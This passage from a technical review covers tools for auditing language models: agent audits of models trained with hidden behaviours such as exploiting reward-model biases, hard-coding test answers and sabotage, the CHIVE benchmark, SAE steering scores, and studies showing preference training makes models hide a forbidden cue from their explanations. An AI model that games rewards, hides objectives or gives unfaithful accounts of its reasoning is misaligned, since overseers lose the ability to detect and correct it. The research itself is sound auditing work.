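Before the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues ran simpler tests of their tools. In one, a language model that already knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence of it. This is much easier than working out the behaviour from the output, and tools that did well did not always help the agent doing the audits. A person who already knows a model's hidden behaviour would probably overrate a tool in the same way. The researchers call the difference between a tool's test results and its usefulness to the agent the tool-to-agent gap, and they give three reasons for it.

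Agents often fail to use the tools they have. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Agents without the helper succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the helper version reliably brought out. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract agents from methods that work. The summaries in the table above came from Petri, a program that holds staged conversations with a model. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the Petri agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone. Petri did help agents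 detect undue deference to users, which they found in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. Steering models towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have and the agents followed up these confessions. The false confessions were very plausible as explanations, but unfaithful.

Even relevant evidence may not lead an agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was cheating on the tests. Petri's summaries of another model described enthusiasm that grew throughout each conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

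### Natural language autoencoders in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that aimed for high scores from its reward model and tested whether an NLA would help an agent audit it. They trained the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original trial. To succeed, the auditor had to show that the model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the fictional study. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until its grades agreed with their own on 22 reports.

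Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case, because they revealed features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

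NLAs helped agents only to connect a behaviour with its cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They also did not help when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. In that condition, agents found the documents almost at once by searching for terms such as "reward model".

Two features of the design probably made the NLA's task easier. The researchers trained it on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so the part that writes the descriptions had learned about the fictional study. It could have named the study from memory even if the activation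 did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept something close to this, since they interpret the result as training that brings out the model's latent knowledge. Bringing out latent knowledge is useful for exposing a secret, but it is weaker evidence that a description reports what is in a particular activation.

Anthropic also used NLAs to study behaviour that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without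 mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this.

### Causal claims about natural behaviour

Nobody knows the cause of a natural behaviour in advance, so a report can't be checked against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues run experiments instead, using a four-step pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce causal claims.

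1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour it writes a yes/no question that determines whether an answer shows it, and this question stays fixed.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new answers to each version. Another model applies the fixed question to every answer.
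4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 8 out of 10.

When explaining a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote in 26 of 30 answers that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

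Each claim asserts that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The experiment measures

change = |rate after the edit − rate before the edit|

The claim counts as true if the change is at least 50 points and as false if it is at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard anything in between, so that chance variation rarely decides a label. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 25/30, or 83 points, so that claim counts as true. The false claims are plausible too, since the investigator had thought each edit worth testing. The researchers treat only the measured results as the truth, not the investigator's written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

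They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose result did not recur on a second run, and claims whose edit had changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma, roughly half of them true.

The test measures whether a tool helps a predictor judge these claims. The predictor, an AI agent, sees the conversation, a description of the behaviour, its original rate and the proposed edit. It cannot run the edit and must estimate the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also use one of three tools up to five times per claim. With an activation oracle, they choose a stretch of the conversation and ask a question about its activations. With an NLA or an SAE, they choose up to 32 positions in the text. For each position, the NLA returns a written description, and the SAE returns the labels of the 15 most active features.

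Each score below is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or text positions did not help Opus 4.8 either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without any gain.

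### What the descriptions left out

The tools did influence the predictors. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's yes/no judgement on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues then searched the NLA's output for explicit statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When they searched the descriptions of every position in the conversation, the figure was still only 1.2%, so the low rate was not just due to the predictor choosing the wrong positions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the supposed cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

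Weaker hints were common. A judge that was not told which claims were true found some support in the NLA's output for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These hints carry information, but the predictor could already get nearly all of it from the conversation, and adding them to its prediction raised the score by 0.001.

One case shows how a plausible description can mislead a predictor. A user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer. The NLA's descriptions at the point of the lookup listed well-known streamers, and the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. The predictor gave the correct claim a probability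 of 0.56 without the NLA and 0.32 with it.

The NLA helped in another case. Gemma wrongly explained the expression \*&a5, in code recovered from a compiled program, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first thought that the surrounding code had prompted this answer. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never recovered code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised an association between the expression and compiler optimisation. The predictor then raised the probability of the correct claim from 0.25 to 0.72.

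### Planted and natural behaviours compared

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the trials on planted behaviours, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. The contrast is large for NLAs but small for SAEs, which gave little benefit in AuditBench and did not reliably help in the NLA trial. Tools that worked on internal states improved the average result for only one of AuditBench's four groups of models.

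Planted behaviours may be easier to spot in activations than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the prompt. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can often recover the word by listing the concepts active as the model begins its reply and picking out any that the conversation doesn't explain. But the cause of a natural behaviour in CHIVE is usually part of the prompt itself. Gemma's activations would presumably represent the names max and min whether or not those names caused its mistake, so finding them there wouldn't show that they caused it.

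The auditor's task also differs between the trials. Someone looking for a planted behaviour has to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of possibilities, so an unexpected mention of reward models is a valuable lead. In CHIVE, the predictor receives the hypothesis and has to judge whether it is correct, so a tool that is good at suggesting hypotheses could still fail this test.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors gain much from help with hypotheses when they already have a specific behaviour to explain. They described four of Anthropic's NLA case studies, including the replies in foreign languages and the rigged calculator, without mentioning the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their top five hypotheses. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that the NLA's contribution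 was modest, although there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The result also doesn't apply to the audit in which agents had to find an unknown objective.

Neither kind of trial closely matches an audit of a deployed model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely during ordinary training. CHIVE includes only behaviours that change in response to a clean edit of the prompt, and a model that pursued a hidden objective in every conversation might not change in response to any such edit.

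### The ban on interventions

The predictors in CHIVE could read activations but not alter anything. This rule was necessary because changing the prompt would have given them the answer, and changing the activations would have come close. But it excludes the uses of these tools that have the best evidence of faithfulness. CHIVE does not test, for example, editing an NLA description and steering the model with the difference, as Anthropic did with the rhyme about the rabbit. Reading the output of these tools did not help the predictors, but features and descriptions may still be useful for choosing or carrying out an intervention.

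An auditor who can query the model would skip the prediction and run the edit. A CHIVE investigation costs about $2 in fees for Claude, and a measured change in behaviour is better evidence than the predictors' judgements. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Auditors have less reason to trust a tool on such questions if it adds nothing when researchers can check the answer.

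The reason for the failure is still uncertain. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case an auditor would need to study the model's weights or trace its computation. Or activations may contain it but current tools fail to express it, which better training could fix. The ban also makes it impossible to know the highest achievable score, because some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

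### AI agents in place of human auditors

AuditBench tested 13 combinations of tools 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits. No group of people could do that many, so some comparisons are possible only with agents. But the results then depend on how well the agent uses its tools. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a human expert might have tried text completion more often or recognised the feature for programming formats as a clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. People might also benefit less than the agent did from the most successful tools, which return up to 100 results at a time.

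In the CHIVE results, NLA descriptions barely changed the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but sharply reduced Gemini's, which shows that the same output can affect readers differently. Human readers could respond either way, and Hong and Roth's comparison of language models with people gives little reason to assume that agents resemble people. The finding of no uplift is therefore well supported for these three AI predictors but uncertain for human auditors.

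In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an AI agent audit five models without knowing which of them Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. The benign models make this a better test of false alarms than AuditBench's ten guesses. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The trial also tested Anthropic's auditing procedure as a whole, so it does not show what any one tool contributed.

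## Scoring explanations both ways and selecting on both scores

Audit trials measure whether a tool helped an auditor, but not whether the explanations people find convincing are also faithful. Testing that requires scoring the same explanations for both plausibility and causal effect. If the two scores rose together, an auditor could use the one that is easier to obtain in place of the other. Studies have reported weakly positive, near-zero and negative relationships, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured plausibility and faithfulness.

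### Ninety autoencoders with two scores each

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* makes this comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and their feature labels. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, 30 on each of three open language models. Each set of 30 covered five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity, with about 50 to 820 features active at a time. Every SAE had about 16,000 features, and its two scores were averages over 100 random features.

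For the label score, a language model used each label to predict the feature's activity on 14 new passages. Ten were random passages, which seldom activate a feature in a very sparse SAE. A model that always predicted no activity could therefore be right on about 10 of the 14 passages (71%), even with a useless label.

For the steering score, the researchers pushed the model's activation h along the feature's direction v:

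h → h + α·m·v

where m is the feature's maximum activation and α sets the strength. The model answered ten ordinary instructions while they did this. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the feature's concept (C), whether it was relevant to the instruction (I) and whether it read fluently (F).

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best of six strengths, and the other five to compute the score.

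The researchers then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was 0.54 among the 15 sparsest SAEs, but it fell to 0.18 at about 160 active features and was slightly negative at the two densest levels. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.165, with an interval that includes zero, so some of the overall correlation may come from differences in sparsity. These figures also describe whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature has more effect than a badly labelled one in the same SAE, which is what an auditor reading one label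 wants to know.

A weak correlation is not surprising, since SAEs trained on randomised models, which have learned nothing, can earn similar label scores.

### Selecting features by a change in confidence

Many SAE features do almost nothing when amplified, and the researchers suspected that these were hiding a stronger relation. They therefore looked for a quick way to pick out the features that matter. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without the feature amplified:

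C_k(p) = −(1/k) · (sum of log p over the k most probable tokens)

ΔC_k = C_k(p with the feature amplified) − C_k(p without)

The researchers used k = 1, a tenfold amplification and the neutral opening "From my experience,". With k = 1, the measure depends only on the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −log 0.8 + log 0.2, or about −1.39. They kept the features with the largest changes in either direction.

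ΔC does not depend on which token is most likely. If amplification changed the most likely token from "I" with probability 0.3 to "cake" with probability 0.3, ΔC would be zero, although the feature had changed the output. A feature that made the model repeat one meaningless word would get a large ΔC.

Even so, the selected features steered better. The table compares them with features chosen by the output score, which *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) had proposed earlier. This score measures whether amplifying a feature promotes the words it is expected to promote.

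| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The maximum is 2, so steering remained poor even with the best features. The researchers report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply only about 30%. They also tried several cut-offs and kept the best subset of features for each SAE, which may have inflated the results.

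When they repeated the correlation, it had disappeared (−0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective features. However, the new correlation is between the label score and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering, whereas the earlier one used the steering score itself.

Suppose selection doubles every SAE's steering score, so that one with poor labels goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and one with good labels goes from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gain 100%, so label quality has no correlation with the gain, yet the SAE with better labels still steers twice as well. The reported result therefore means good labels don't predict which SAEs benefit from selection. It doesn't settle whether labels and steering are unrelated among the selected features.

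### Why steering is an imperfect stand-in for faithfulness

Steering shows what a feature can do when someone makes it unusually strong, but an auditor more often wants to know what caused a particular output. A feature for a film studio might turn any review positive when amplified, but if it was inactive on a given review, it can't explain that review's rating. Switching the feature off on that review would be a more direct test of whether it affected the rating.

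The steering score also mixes the causal effect with the quality of the text. An answer that fully contains the concept (C = 2) but is only partly relevant and partly fluent (I = F = 1) scores 1.2 out of 2. That deduction makes sense for someone who wants to control a model, but awkward prose doesn't make the label less accurate.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a strong enough intervention forces the model into a fixed output, which is trivial to describe. They recommend comparing interventions of equal strength, measured by how much each one changes the model's predictions.

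Steering one feature also affects others. An SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so many feature directions partly overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 5 units along one also adds about 3 along the other. The steered feature may then appear to control a behaviour that an overlapping feature controls.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found signs of this in features related to refusing requests. For each feature, they measured the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Crowded features, those with many close neighbours, tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 for 73 features in Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

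Khan and colleagues think that crowded features need less steering strength because their neighbours contribute to the effect, but they did not measure that contribution. The strengths are also approximate, because their keyword test caught only 57.5% of refusals. If their explanation is right, a steering score partly measures a feature's position in its SAE, and a label can score well because of an effect produced by a whole group of features.

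### Highlights that do well on both scores

The most optimistic result for highlighted words comes from Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*. They applied six explanation methods to classifiers of film reviews, short spoken-style commands and newsgroup posts, built on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. They measured faithfulness by replacing words with padding, as in the deletion tests. To measure plausibility, they asked GPT-4 to rank the words as a person would and checked how well each method agreed with its ranking. GPT-4's rankings correlated with those of one language researcher at between 0.71 and 0.86.

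LIME and Shapley values scored highest on both measures. A Shapley value averages a word's effect on the output over every order in which the words could be added. For BERT on newsgroup posts, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values and 0.69 for LIME, while no method based on attention or gradients scored above 0.44. On the two datasets of short texts, the top four words from Shapley values and from LIME each overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60%.

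Much of that overlap could arise by chance, because the texts averaged only seven to nine words and two random choices of four words would agree on about half. Over the full ranking, the methods and GPT-4 were only weakly correlated. Shapley values and LIME also have an advantage in this test because, like the test itself, they work by removing words and checking how the output changes.

GPT-4's own choices reached a comprehensiveness of 0.58 on the newsgroup posts, better than all the attention and gradient methods, although GPT-4 saw only the text and the label. Presumably the classifiers relied mostly on the words a sensible person would pick, so the two aims rarely conflicted. Lu and Ma show that these aims can be compatible on ordinary examples, but they did not test classifiers with a hidden fault.

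### Written explanations and a reported trade-off

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for written explanations. The classifiers it studies take both images and text as input, for instance to decide whether a meme is offensive. These classifiers cannot explain their decisions, so a small language model, GPT-2, receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and generates a one-sentence explanation.

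The researchers compared two versions of this explainer. The plain version learned only to imitate reference explanations. People wrote these for two of the datasets, and GPT-4o wrote them for the memes. The full version, CAuSE, also learned to match the classifier's answers, including those it gave after the researchers swapped some internal activations between inputs.

To measure causal faithfulness, they searched for a change to the classifier's internal representation that would alter the classifier's answer. They then fed the altered representation to the explainer and checked whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of this agreement and the share of cases in which the explainer produced a usable answer. They measured plausibility by how much each explanation's wording overlapped with its reference.

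CAuSE had a higher causal score than the plain version in all 12 combinations of four classifiers and three datasets. Its single-word overlap with the reference explanations was lower in 11 combinations and equal in one. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, but the amount of overlap lost for a given gain in causal score varied greatly between combinations.

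| Classifier and task | Causal score, plain version | Causal score, CAuSE | Word overlap, plain version | Word overlap, CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB, offensive memes | 18.2 | 52.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| VisualBERT, questions about pictures | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-VL, claims about pictures | 77.9 | 80.8 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| FLAVA, questions about pictures | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

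Training nearly tripled the causal score with CLIP+MFB without reducing the overlap in wording. With FLAVA, the causal score barely moved and most of the overlap disappeared. A fixed conflict between plausibility and causal faithfulness would not produce such different results, so much of the loss probably depends on how the training went in each case.

The causal score can also mislead. For CLIP+MFB on memes, agreement among usable answers fell from 83% to 55%. The combined score still rose because CAuSE gave a usable answer in 50% of cases, up from 10%.

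A more serious problem is that the causal score compares answers, not reasons. An explanation with the right answer and an invented reason would score as well as one with the real reason. For example, one classifier said yes when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The plain version referred to the sky above the clouds, while CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". The researchers take CAuSE's reason as a sign that the classifier was using a shortcut. It may have been, but they could have tested this by showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

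Human ratings cast some doubt on the trade-off. Two people rated 150 explanations on a five-point scale without seeing the references. They rated CAuSE's explanations slightly higher as coherent justifications of the classifier's answer (2.49 against 2.29) and slightly lower for fluency (2.79 against 3.09). Resemblance to the reasons people give and persuasiveness are both called plausibility, but here resemblance fell while persuasiveness rose slightly.

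*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and causal faithfulness when language models explain their own answers. GPT-4o rated plausibility, and the researchers measured causal faithfulness by patching activations. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do well on both. That pattern could arise because capable models are better at most things, and it would not help an auditor choose between two explanations from the same model. The researchers also urge caution because their sample was small.

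### Choosing features by what they do

If convincing labels don't reliably identify features that matter, auditors can select features directly by a causal score. To find the tokens that a feature should promote, Arad and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into predictions, and take the 20 tokens with the highest values. They then give each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20.

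For the output score, they amplify the feature by a factor of 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest:

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high only if amplification makes an expected word very likely. It takes a single run of the model per feature, because the value of P without amplification is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

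In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few sampled features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. One early feature activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0 made the model write sensible sentences about hair.

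A label based on activating text would fit the "primary" feature well and the "hair" feature badly. This helps explain why label scores and steering scores agree so poorly. The features that most directly influence the output are often those whose effects are hardest to infer from their activating text.

Dropping features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of expected words in each steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping the same number at random made no real difference. Some of this improvement is expected because the output score and the test both count the same 20 tokens. An independent benchmark, AxBench, provides better evidence. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that the benchmark's creators had published. In their own runs, filtering raised the score less, from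 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Simply asking the model to mention the concept scored about 1.07.

Selecting features by the strength of their statistical link to a behaviour seems less reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. An SAE often splits one concept among several similar features, and those with lower scores could steer about as well as the top few.

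Someone who wants to steer a model can discard an ineffective feature and use another, but an auditor who discards every feature with a low output score may lose the one that detects the trigger of a hidden behaviour. Early features can have low output scores because they influence the output only through later computation. A high score is still a good reason to trust a claim about a feature's effect.

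### Labels written from a feature's effects

Auditors can keep a feature and improve its label instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about competition in business. A labeller who saw only that text would probably write something about finance. Amplifying the feature pushes the model's output towards the idea of war. The text and the effect together suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would reveal alone.

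The researchers compared three sources of evidence for labelling features. The usual source is the text that activates the feature most. The second is the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, computed with one matrix multiplication. The third is the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on random text. In each case, GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a label.

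The researchers then tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model completed open-ended prompts, and did the same for two random features. A judge who saw the label had to pick which of the three sets of texts came from amplifying the labeled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

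Labels from activating text usually scored higher on the input test, and labels from effects usually scored higher on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence scored higher on both tests than any single kind, except on one model, where a method that generates many labels from activating text and keeps the best one still scored highest on the input test. On Gemma-2, the combinations improved on the best single source by 6 to 10 points.

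The researchers also had a language model merge the labels into a single, more cohesive description, and these summaries did worse on both tests. Nobody rated how readable they were, but smoothing the text probably removed details needed to do well on the tests. Placing the labels side by side gave the best results on the output test.

They also read the labels of 100 features that had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the label from activating text and the label from favoured tokens had much the same meaning. In 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the label from tokens was a broader version of the other. In the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear connection. An auditor who read only one label from such a pair would have had a convincing, tested account of part of what the feature does.

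Labels based on effects can describe features that have never been seen to activate. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs stayed inactive on a large collection of text. Using the new labels and token lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts that activated 62% of the inactive features they sampled from the model's main pathway between layers, but only 9% of those from its feed-forward components. This could be useful in an audit, because the trigger for a hidden behaviour may not appear in any public dataset. However, in most of the successful cases a single token was enough to activate the feature, which gives little evidence of when it would activate in normal use.

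The output test is fairly easy to pass, since a vague label such as "business" could distinguish a feature from two unrelated ones without accurately describing its effect. Yet the best labels passed only about 66% of the time for features on the main pathway and 45 to 50% for the feed-forward components. The researchers describe the test as noisy. Their two methods can also describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, and a feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, may promote no particular words.

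Paulo and colleagues had earlier scored labels by how much a text written under the intervention raises a language model's probability of the label:

score = average of [log P(label | text with the intervention) − log P(label | normal text)]

One of their features made a model write about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. They found a weak negative correlation between scores based on activating text and the intervention score. The two scores were for different explanations of each feature, so the correlation is evidence that features easy to describe by their inputs may be hard to describe by their effects. It does not show that making a label more accurate about inputs makes it less accurate about effects.

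### Choosing among five explanations

An auditor who has both scores needs a rule for choosing an explanation. Suppose five explanations of the film classifier are available, with invented scores from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 2rc/(r + c), where r is the readability score and c is the causal score.

| Explanation | Readability | Causal score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
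| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.683 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.583 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.450 |

We can rule out only D without deciding how much each quality matters, because B beats it on both scores. Each of the others beats every rival on at least one score. For example, A is the most readable, and E is more readable than B, C or D.

Ranking the explanations by readability selects A, which has almost nothing to do with what the classifier did. An auditor who picks the explanation that reads best is ranking this way, perhaps without realising it.

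Ranking by causal score puts C first, which is reasonable here because C is still fairly readable. But if the list also contained a printout of the classifier's weights, with a readability score of 0.02 and a causal score of 1.0, the same rule would put the printout first.

The harmonic mean is low when either score is very low, which rules out both A and the printout. B has the highest harmonic mean, but by only 0.003. If C's causal score were 0.92 instead of 0.90, C would rank first with 0.688. C already ranks first on an ordinary average, by 0.725 to 0.700, so the choice between B and C depends on the formula, and nobody has a strong reason to prefer one formula over the other.

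It also depends on the scale of the causal scores. A tester who used a weaker intervention might get causal scores half as large for all five explanations. C would then beat B by 0.495 to 0.436, although the explanations had not changed. Ranking by causal score would still select C, and B would still beat D on both scores.

A different approach is to require a minimum causal score and choose the most readable explanation that meets it. If the minimum is 0.5, explanations B, C and D qualify, and B is chosen because it is the most readable. This suits an audit better, because readability can't make up for a missing cause. An auditor with time to study a difficult explanation could instead choose the one with the highest causal score among those with a readability of at least 0.5, which is C.

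With a floor, the result depends on where the auditor sets it. At 0.65, B drops out and only C remains, so the auditor should fix the floor before seeing the scores. An explanation also gets no credit for exceeding the floor. A new explanation that scored 0.81 for readability and 0.50 for cause would replace B, even though its causal score is 0.10 lower and its readability score is only 0.01 higher.

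Measurement error matters most for scores near the floor. If each causal score has a margin of error of 0.05, D's true score could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, so it could be above or below the floor. An auditor can require the lower end of the interval to clear the floor. B still passes under that rule, with a lower end of 0.55, but D fails with 0.45.

Choosing the best of many candidates adds a bias, because the winner's measured score is partly luck. Suppose an auditor generates 100 explanations that all have a true causal score of 0.4, and the passing score is 0.5. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.1, about 16 explanations will appear to pass. The auditor would then choose the most readable of those 16, even though its true score is too low. Retesting it on new inputs would expose most such errors.

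None of these rules can select an explanation better than the best candidate. If no candidate meets the floor, the auditor should report that instead of lowering the floor until a readable explanation passes.

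## Training explanations to be readable and faithful

Developers can train models to produce better explanations instead of choosing among existing ones. The result depends on what the training rewards, and much of language models' ordinary training rewards text that people approve of.

### What a judge of text rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human feedback helps models imitate human reasoning, and warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations may make those explanations less faithful.

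The judge, whether a person or a reward model, has access only to the text. If a model copies an answer and then writes out a neat calculation, the judge can't tell whether the calculation produced the answer. Admitting to the copying might even lower the model's score.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Truthful or Fabricated?* In the first, Llama-3.1-8B solved algebra problems with a list of worked solutions in the prompt. The list could include the solution to the problem itself, which the model was told not to use. In the second, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told to avoid stereotypes. To find out whether the model had used the forbidden cue, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and checked whether the answer changed.

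The model relied on the cues even before further training. Its accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 percentage points higher when the solution was available, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution differed by only 1.6 points. When the researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

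They also sampled ten responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the one the reward model scored highest to the one it scored lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue suggested, gave a different answer without the cue, and never mentioned the cue.

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model causal evidence. When the model gave the suggested answer with the cue but a different answer without it, they added a sentence to the response, such as a statement that the model had used the solutions, before the reward model scored it. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations.

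| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Larger reward model, text only | 27.2 | 20.8 |
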